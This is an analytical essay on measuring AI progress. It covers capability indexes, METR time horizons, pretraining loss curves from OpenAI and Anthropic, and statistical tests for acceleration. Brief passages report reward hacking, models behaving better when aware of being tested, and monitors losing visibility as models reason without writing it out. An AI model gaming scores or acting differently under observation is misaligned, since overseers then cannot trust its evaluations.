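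The most promising reply is that a scale can earn its unit by predicting something outside the benchmarks. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, an earlier essay on the subject, doubts that pooling many tasks cancels out their distortions and recommends checking scores against real-world measures. Ho and colleagues have a result of this kind:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Each rise of about 0.19 in capability doubles the predicted time horizon, at both the low and high ends of the range. A scale with very uneven steps would probably not show such a simple relation. But the formula fits just as well if ability is measured as e^(3.69 × capability), which is proportional to the time horizon. The formula therefore cannot show whether equal gains in ability are equal numbers of doublings in the time horizon or equal numbers of hours added to it.

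Prices could provide another check. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a capability score to adjust the prices of AI services for quality, and notes that the score's arbitrary zero and unit do not affect the resulting price index. Uneven steps on the scale could still affect the index, unless the analysis allowed for a nonlinear relation between price and capability.

A more radical approach defines the unit before any model takes the test. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, asks models to continue sequences and measures the difficulty of each in bits. This measure combines the length of the simplest description of the pattern, as judged by a small language model, with the logarithm of the number of steps needed to carry it out. The scale has a true zero, and each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the pattern. Among twelve models, performance fell as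 difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79), and the models' abilities correlated with the ECI at 0.76.

Scores in bits don't depend on which other models took the test, but they still depend on the language model that does the judging, and sequences are only one kind of reasoning. The rate of progress also still depends on whether it is measured in steps or multiples. Ten more bits mean about 1,000 times as much search, so a model that gains ten bits every year improves steadily in bits but exponentially in the amount of search it can match.

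### Which claims about trends survive

Claims that depend only on the order of scores, such as the claim that the best models keep improving, stay true if the scores are renumbered without changing their order. Delays between models also stay the same, because they compare dates at the same level of ability. If a freely downloadable model matches the score that the best private model had nine months earlier, it is nine months behind on every version of the scale.

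Researchers can also measure savings in computing power by comparing models of equal capability. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that reached roughly the same capability with less training computation. The computation needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. This estimate is very imprecise, but unlike their main estimate of sixfold, it hardly depends on the spacing of the scale.

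Two companies' speeds can be compared over the same stretch of the scale, even if its steps are unequal. If one company takes a year to get from 130 to 150 on the ECI and another takes two, the first was twice as fast on average, and renumbering the points in between would not change that. But renumbering can change whether the frontier appears to accelerate, because the frontier passes each level only once, so its earlier and later speeds cover different stretches of the scale. The evidence for acceleration is stronger if companies at different levels all speed up at the same date. Renumbering changes levels but not dates, so no single renumbering could make all their trends straight.

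People can roughly compare distances on a scale without having an exact unit. Most would agree, for example, that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Lewis grants that people can judge AI progress in this way, and that ability is closer to a straight-line function of the ECI than of the ECI raised to the 250th power. Such judgments rule out absurd scales but not moderate distortions. The rise from 6 to 14 ECI points a year would disappear if each point gained by reasoning models represented about 43% as much ability as each point gained by conventional ones. That is a large distortion, but Lord was willing to change the relative size of steps by a factor of two to remove an inconvenient correlation.

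## Human working time as the unit

METR describes a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured in hours of skilled human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. Unlike an ECI point, which has no meaning outside its index, an hour is a familiar unit of fixed length. But an extra hour of human work, or a doubling of it, represents the same gain in ability everywhere on the chart only if human time keeps a steady relation to difficulty.

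### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR counts work as a single task only if it can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new problem.

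METR then pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. Around four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. Drew Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

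Each model attempts every task six times, within a limit on time and text. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed the scoring program without doing the work. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but their speed doesn't count.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, p is the model's chance of success, α reflects the model's ability, and β is the penalty for each doubling of task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which p is 50% and 80%. The table shows an invented model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6.

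| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

This model's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio in 2025. The gap was much wider in METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure is more relevant to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, though it still allows one failure in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

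A model's 50% horizon mostly reflects how many tasks of a given length it can do, and much less how reliably it does any one of them. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern throughout METR's data. If success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have had the same outcome every time, but 83% did.

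### Doubling every seven months, or every 3.6

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and 10 for one of 3.6 months. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon after one year would be about 39 hours (roughly one working week) at the slower rate and 120 hours (three working weeks) at the faster one. After two years, it would have grown by a factor of 11 at the slower rate and 100 at the faster one.

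The 2025 paper found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, old and new |
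|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 and 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 and 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 and 17 times |

The first row hardly tests the new suite, since METR reused the old estimates for models from before 2023. In the last row, the doubling time falls by only 20 days, but yearly growth rises from 10-fold to 17-fold. The models had not improved in the meantime, but METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The new suite gave lower horizons for two versions of GPT-4 (by 35% and 57%) and higher ones for the later models GPT-5 (by 55%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (by 11%), which made the trend line steeper.

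METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It also switched to different software for running the models, but this made almost no difference on the new tasks. The new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of theirs.

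### The shortage of long tasks

The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other times are estimates. Adding long tasks still narrowed the margins of error. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's authors, gives Opus 4.5's original horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, with an upper limit more than four times as high. The new suite puts the horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

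The improvement was soon insufficient for newer models. Cotra attributes the very wide uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 to a nearly saturated task suite, and notes that human completion times are more often guessed for long tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers 16 hours the limit of reliable measurement, so the chart could show that a model was beyond this range, but hardly how far.

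Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026, adding tasks estimated to take people much longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones, since seven months of growth at that rate, roughly the time between Opus 4.6 and Astra, would lengthen a 12-hour horizon to about 46 hours.

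The doubling time depends heavily on the estimated task times. If the estimates for the newest and longest tasks were double the true times, while those for the older tasks were right, Astra's horizon would be 23 hours instead of 46. The horizon would then have doubled about once in those seven months instead of twice, which would return the doubling time to its 2025 level. An error of that size would be easy to make when estimating how long a week's work takes.

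### Choosing the curve

Every point on METR's chart comes from a fitted curve, so it depends partly on the curve's assumed shape. Alexander Barry examined these assumptions in a March 2026 research update in METR's *Notes*. METR's original method gives each model its own slope, β. Among other variations, Barry tried a single β for all models.

The slope most affects the estimated horizons of the strongest models. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks, and the suite has too few longer tasks to show how quickly its success declines. Its 50% horizon would be about 20 hours with a β of 0.6, but nearly 100 hours with a β of 0.3. Fitting a shared slope uses the other models' results to help estimate β, but it assumes that task length affects every model to the same degree.

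Barry found that the shared slope predicted held-out results better. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this in tests where it beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. This is a good reason to prefer the shared slope within the range of the data, but a weaker reason to trust it beyond that range, where there are hardly any results to test it against.

*How to game the METR plot* (2025) makes a broader criticism, that METR's assumption of a logistic curve itself produces the trend. It argues that, under this assumption, a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the straight line on the logarithmic chart. It adds that METR tends to test models it expects to advance the frontier, on the kinds of task where developers are trying to improve performance.

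The criticism goes too far, because the calculation does not use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian stress that this makes the exponential growth an empirical finding. If the best models had stopped improving for two years, the same logistic curve would have produced a flat line. The criticism is fairer about individual data points, because when a suite has only a dozen or so tasks longer than a working day, success on one or two of them can noticeably raise a leading model's horizon.

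### Whether twice as long means equally harder

Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They fitted a flexible curve from time to difficulty, requiring only that longer tasks never become easier on average. They also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. To test the model, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. The flexible curve did better than the shared slope on all 12 measures, although the margin was often small relative to the uncertainty.

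Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability can move a model across that range. That is almost four doublings, or more than two years of apparent progress at one doubling every seven months. For several models, the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval.

The reanalysis gives more support to the overall trend. Its statistical model also estimates each AI's ability separately from any human time. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled those abilities to minutes, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the new horizons did. METR's method assumes a straight line across the flat stretch, so it measures ability on the suite as a whole. Its published horizons may therefore be a better guide to progress than to how many minutes of work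 a model can handle.

Neither analysis had any tasks longer than about 30 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is already past that point. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason in principle why the roughly straight relation between task length and difficulty should continue there. If it has another flat stretch, where difficulty barely rises with length, a small improvement would lengthen horizons sharply. If it is steep, even a large improvement would lengthen them only a little.

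### Why a steady gain can look exponential

The time a task takes humans may grow exponentially with its difficulty. Someone who tries one combination a second needs at most 17 minutes to open a lock with three dials, 2.8 hours with four and 28 hours with five. If a machine masters one more dial each year, its progress is steady when measured in dials, but its time horizon grows tenfold a year. Lewis compares measures of AI capability to a funhouse mirror, and this is one way they could distort the rate of progress.

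The same result can also arise if long tasks consist of many steps and any mistake causes failure. With a 1% risk of error at each step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the risk to 0.5% doubles that to 138 steps, and each further halving doubles it again. The horizon would then grow exponentially as long as the error rate kept halving, even though each halving would be a smaller improvement in percentage points than the last.

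If every step in a task carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured about a fifth, and the first figures for Opus 4.6 gave about a fourteenth. Success therefore declines more gradually with task length than equal risk per step would predict, so a chain of such steps can't be the whole explanation. Tasks of equal length probably differ a lot in difficulty, as GPT-5's results also suggest, and models can often recover from a mistake.

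The data do support the broader argument. Outside the flat stretch, difficulty for AI rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of that time adds about the same amount of difficulty. Exponential growth in hours is therefore not evidence that ability is growing exponentially, though hours are still useful for estimating how much work a model could take over.

### Errors in the human times

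METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler questions this because some of the times are based on only a few attempts, others are estimates, and the average excludes everyone who failed. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and two others haven't finished after six. METR would record about 2.4 hours, although half of those who tried would have needed more than six.

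Taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the margins of error by 14%. Both effects are small compared with the factor of 2.3 that a systematic error could produce, and neither changes the doubling time by as much as 10%.

METR believes its task times are probably longer than an experienced employee would need, because the people it hires lack the background of someone who does the same work every day. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. A chart calibrated on employees who know the project would show shorter horizons for the same models.

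Using estimated rather than measured times can affect the slope too. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with estimated times on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and found a doubling time of under three months. If the estimates were too low for the easy problems in particular, they stretched the scale and made progress look faster than it was. The difference in tasks could also explain the shorter doubling time.

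### Software as a sample of reasoning

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use. The time horizon therefore measures several abilities, of which reasoning is only one. Working time is also an imperfect sign of how much reasoning a task needs. An expert may solve a puzzle that depends on one insight in a minute, whereas renaming a thousand badly labelled files by hand takes a day but little thought.

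METR has also calculated time horizons in other fields. The horizons followed similar exponential trends but differed greatly in length, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model can have a horizon of hours in one field and minutes in another, so no single horizon describes its ability across fields. The similar trends are still some evidence of general progress.

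In some fields the method hardly works. METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success in understanding videos. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, based on thousands of evaluations by workers, in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success on a broad range of economic tasks. If longer tasks are not reliably harder for AI, a longer horizon is weak evidence of greater ability. Software is one of the fields where human time works better as a unit. This helps METR's chart but makes it risky to generalise from software to other fields.

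People nevertheless use the chart to make general claims. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that many people share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers. METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), points out that every task in the suite is self-contained, while most months-long work requires collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. The suite has no tasks in which a model exchanges several messages with a person, so its results can't distinguish between the two. An AI that could do everything people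 can might have no finite horizon, since no length of task would bring its success rate down to 50%. The curve would then have to rise faster than exponentially at some point, but Kwa says there is little data on how sharply it would rise.

### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update includes tasks without a checkable answer. In one, models had to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. In another, they had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Accounts differ on how well the models did on this second task. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work requiring judgement, while Newsroom America says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

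Training may explain why models lag on such work. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. METR's original tasks can be checked by a program, so models may have improved faster on them than at reasoning in general, though the move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" suggests that their judgement has also been improving.

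Those two grades are too coarse to give a growth rate. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. These tasks need human judges, who are slow and expensive and may change their standards as they see better work.

Automatic scoring can also overstate success on ordinary programming tasks. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. If reviewers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, a model could never succeed more than 50% of the time, and its 50% horizon would fall to nearly zero. The horizon's growth rate on METR's chart would be unaffected, and readers could not detect the problem from the chart.

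### Horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published figures for how well their models do on the companies' own work. Naam compares these with benchmark horizons at 80% reliability. The longest horizon that Naam derives from ECI scores for 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' own horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

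These ratios exaggerate the gap because they compare each company's models with the best from any company. Matching the models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41, which implies benchmark horizons of six to seven hours. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation, well above the 16 hours that METR's earlier suite could measure reliably. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found that models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original suite.

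Part of the remaining gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, while the companies' figures may refer to their own employees. An employee may do in half an hour what takes a newcomer two hours, which would make the internal horizon a quarter as long for the same work.

Some of the tasks employees assign may also be impossible, an objection that Naam addresses. Suppose 15% of them are. To succeed at 80% of all the tasks, a model must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. For the invented model with the one-hour horizon, this would cut the 80% horizon by a factor of five, from 12 minutes to between two and three minutes. If 20% or more of the tasks were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon. This is less of a problem for METR because it checks its tasks before using them.

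Together, the two invented examples produce a factor of 20, more than half of Naam's 33. The real factors are unknown, but the gap matters whatever they are. Somebody deciding whether to hand over a company's research to AI has to deal with missing context and badly chosen tasks, so the horizon of a few minutes may be more useful to them. METR's controlled tasks are more suitable for judging whether models have become better at solving problems.

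Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for the trend. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. But employees choose the tasks, and they may assign harder ones as models improve, which would slow the internal horizon's growth. Four months is also a short test, since a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow only about 2.2 times, and a modest change in the mix of tasks could hide most of that growth.

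## Prediction error as a measure of progress

Benchmarks, capability indexes and time horizons all require tasks hard enough for the best models, and such tasks are getting scarce. Measuring prediction error requires only text. A language model starts out as a base model, which learns to predict the next token in a text. Pretraining loss is the base model's average error in these predictions on text it has not seen.

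The model gives every possible next token a probability. If the correct one gets probability p, the loss on that token is −ln(p), and the pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens in the test text. Perplexity expresses the same result differently:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

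A few surprising tokens can account for most of the loss. Suppose a model gives four correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 90%, 90% and 5%. Its average loss is 0.83, and the last token contributes nine-tenths of it. Better reasoning would help predict that token if it were the result of a calculation, but not if it were a name a programmer chose arbitrarily.

### Why loss suits a trend line

Loss is continuous, so it shows improvements that a test marked right or wrong would miss. If the model in the example raises the probability of the last token from 5% to 10%, its loss falls from 0.83 to 0.65, although its best guess is probably still wrong. Loss also keeps measuring progress after a model would have answered every question on a test correctly. It has a minimum, because some of what people write is unpredictable, but nobody knows exactly what that minimum is. Measuring loss takes little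 compute or labor, since the model processes a fixed text once and nobody has to mark answers.

Loss also follows regular laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found that it falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size, in a set of plots that the podcast CoRecursive uses to explain why larger models kept improving. For computing power C, the law has the form

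loss = a × C^(−b)

When b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about 11%, for example from 1.00 to 0.89 and then to 0.79. Developers can therefore forecast a large model's loss from the losses of smaller models.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives a deeper reason for tracking loss, which is that a good predictor is also a good compressor. Expected text takes fewer bits to store. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one quarter takes two. Pachocki sees most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a huge amount of data. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team behind GPT-4.5 held a similar view. They preferred loss to task benchmarks because they thought a model that predicts unseen text well must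 have found structure in it. There is therefore good reason to expect loss and ability to be related, but this doesn't establish how much ability a given fall in loss represents.

### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in an essay on 22 November 2026. The company had tracked loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For GPT-3.5 and later models, OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, so contamination is less of a worry than on public benchmarks.

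The first two losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the others from 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The last column shows the probability that would give the same loss if a model assigned it to every correct token.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
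| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

Most of the fall in loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had a loss close to GPT-4's, although it came out almost three years later.

OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. It expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where perplexity is about 2, but this is a guess. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the loss curve. Without such a prediction, we don't know how much ability a 0.05 fall in loss adds, and the same fall at a lower loss may add much more or much less.

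### How much faster loss is falling

METR's figure of a sevenfold acceleration comes from fitting two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data, excluding the unreleased model. Cotra and Denain put the break between the lines in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the later one.

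The break is more striking given the power law. If computing power grows by a steady factor each year and nothing else changes, loss should fall by slightly less each year, so even a straight-line decline would require some extra improvement.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts it at about four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. The data cover only 13 models, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of test text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* describes as doubtful but possible.

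OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted its curve. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new method divides the same text into 900 tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the text just as well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the curve may understate progress between 2023 and 2025 and so exaggerate the later acceleration. The change would not explain the steep fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

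In *gw's Shortform*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that the break occurred because OpenAI was catching up. By this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud around March 2026. It could then apply the ideas from those two years together, using computing power it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default.

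If gw is right, the average slope over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the slope since February. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.15, or 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice METR's rate before the break and about a quarter of its rate since. If the catch-up explanation is right, the curve should also flatten once the backlog is used up, but nine months of data are too few to check that.

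Anthropic's curve shows less of a break. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, an average fall of 0.020 a year. By November the best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 0.237, a fall of 0.022 a year since April. Counting an unreleased model from November, which had a loss of 0.225, about doubles the rate since April to 0.043 a year. METR also finds that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, which fits gw's explanation.

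### Equal loss, unequal ability

In his reply for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan compared losses with scores on the AECI, the company's own capability index.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
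| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models have the same loss, but their AECI scores rose by more than 10 points in eight months. GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence against using loss to measure progress, because it predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. This comparison doesn't depend on the AECI having equal steps, since loss ranks the two models in the wrong order. It also doesn't depend much on Anthropic's choice of tests, because o3 is well ahead on Epoch AI's index too.

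The main reason is reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and so cannot affect the loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. This training teaches models to work through a problem at length, but the loss is measured on the base model, which has to assign a probability to each token immediately. OpenAI says that writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

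In 2024 and 2025, loss therefore did not reflect most of what people mean by progress in reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links a clear speed-up in three of its four measures to the arrival of reasoning models, at a time when the prediction loss of OpenAI's models barely changed.

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, showed a break in trend then. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this was because models differ in how well they use additional output as well as in how well they predict text, and both indexes let a model write as much as is useful. Better use of output could raise scores while loss stays flat, and the balance between these two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

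METR's explanation fits the early reasoning models well but explains 2026 less easily. If better prediction and longer output both raise benchmark scores, a sudden improvement in prediction should have made the indexes rise faster, unless gains from longer output slowed at about the same time. Alternatively, a fall in loss may add less to benchmark scores than it used to. METR presents its explanation only as a hypothesis, in a note that went through less review than its full reports.

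### Losses from different companies

Claude Fable 5.2 has a lower loss (0.237) than GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761), but it may not be the better predictor, because each company tests its models on its own code, and some code is much more repetitive than other code. If OpenAI inserted two tokens that every model predicts perfectly after each token in its test text, Astra's loss would drop to 0.254 without any change in the model.

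Every yearly fall in OpenAI's loss would also shrink to a third of its size. The example shows that the raw sizes of the two companies' slopes can't be compared, so oaoage's report that the slopes are comparable cannot refer to raw size. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) makes the safer claim that only the curves' shapes can be compared. In the example, the extra tokens shrink earlier and later falls in the same proportion, so they don't change whether a company's loss began to fall faster, or by what factor.

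The choice of text can also distort the shape of the curve. A developer that adds more code to its training data will probably improve its loss on code faster than its loss on history or law. OpenAI's curve is good evidence that its base models got much better at predicting OpenAI's code in 2026, and reasonable evidence that its pretraining improved in general. But it is poor evidence of how fast its finished models improved at reasoning.

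### Loss as a limit

Loss has a practical advantage as a basis for the common limits that Pachocki proposes. A company can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it may get early warning of abilities that no test has yet revealed.

But a limit based on loss alone could stop the wrong model. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan adds that companies could easily make their loss look worse to stay within the limit. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers its loss. They could change that schedule, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so this would cost developers almost nothing. Making a model look weak on a capability index would require selling a worse product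 or lying about the results. Outsiders would struggle to catch either kind of manipulation on private code, and The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's proposal names no outside verifier.

Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies to train smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue scores by any means. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell as the base models got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

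OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects the AI models that do the monitoring to improve too. Loss may be more informative about this risk than a capability index, because it reflects what a model can do before it writes anything down.

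## Deciding whether progress has sped up

OpenAI's loss curve bent sharply in 2026 while the capability indexes continued much as before, so looking at only one of them could have led to the wrong conclusion about whether progress had sped up. Even on a single measure, the answer depends on where the analyst starts the data, where they place the break and which other trend shapes they consider. Because there are so few leading models, any of these choices can determine the answer.

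### Testing for a break

The simplest test compares one straight line through all the scores with two lines that have different slopes before and after some date. Two lines always fit past scores at least as well as one, because they have more numbers to adjust, so a closer fit is weak evidence that progress has sped up. A fairer test is to hide the latest scores, fit each version to the rest, and check which better predicts the hidden scores.

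When a new model scores well above the trend, nobody can tell whether progress has sped up or that model is unusually good until the next one arrives. Suppose the best models score 100, 103, 106, 109 and 116 at half-yearly intervals. A single line through all five scores predicts 118 for the sixth model, while a second, steeper line starting at the fourth model predicts 123. A sixth score of 123 would favour the steeper line. A sixth score of 115, which matches the original pace, would mean that the fifth model was a one-off.

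### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI ran a test of this kind in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. It compared eight possible shapes for the trend. Three use straight lines: one line throughout, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a line that may bend once at a date the software chooses. The other five can steepen gradually. The most extreme is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

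The researchers fitted each shape to the earliest models and measured its error in predicting the next six months. They then added one more model and repeated the process. On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The conclusion held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways. One version used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another drew a gradual rise from each record to the next, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

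This is good evidence that the three measures did not follow one straight line, but weaker evidence that they followed two. Several of the steepening curves also predicted well, and the choice between them and two lines affects forecasts. Two lines imply steady progress from here on, while a hyperbola implies ever faster progress. The two-line version also had some benefit of hindsight, because Epoch AI chose the dividing line after seeing how well reasoning models had done. The three measures are also not independent, because FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index.

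WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions, which may explain the result. But the WeirdML index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

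### What one early model does to the slopes

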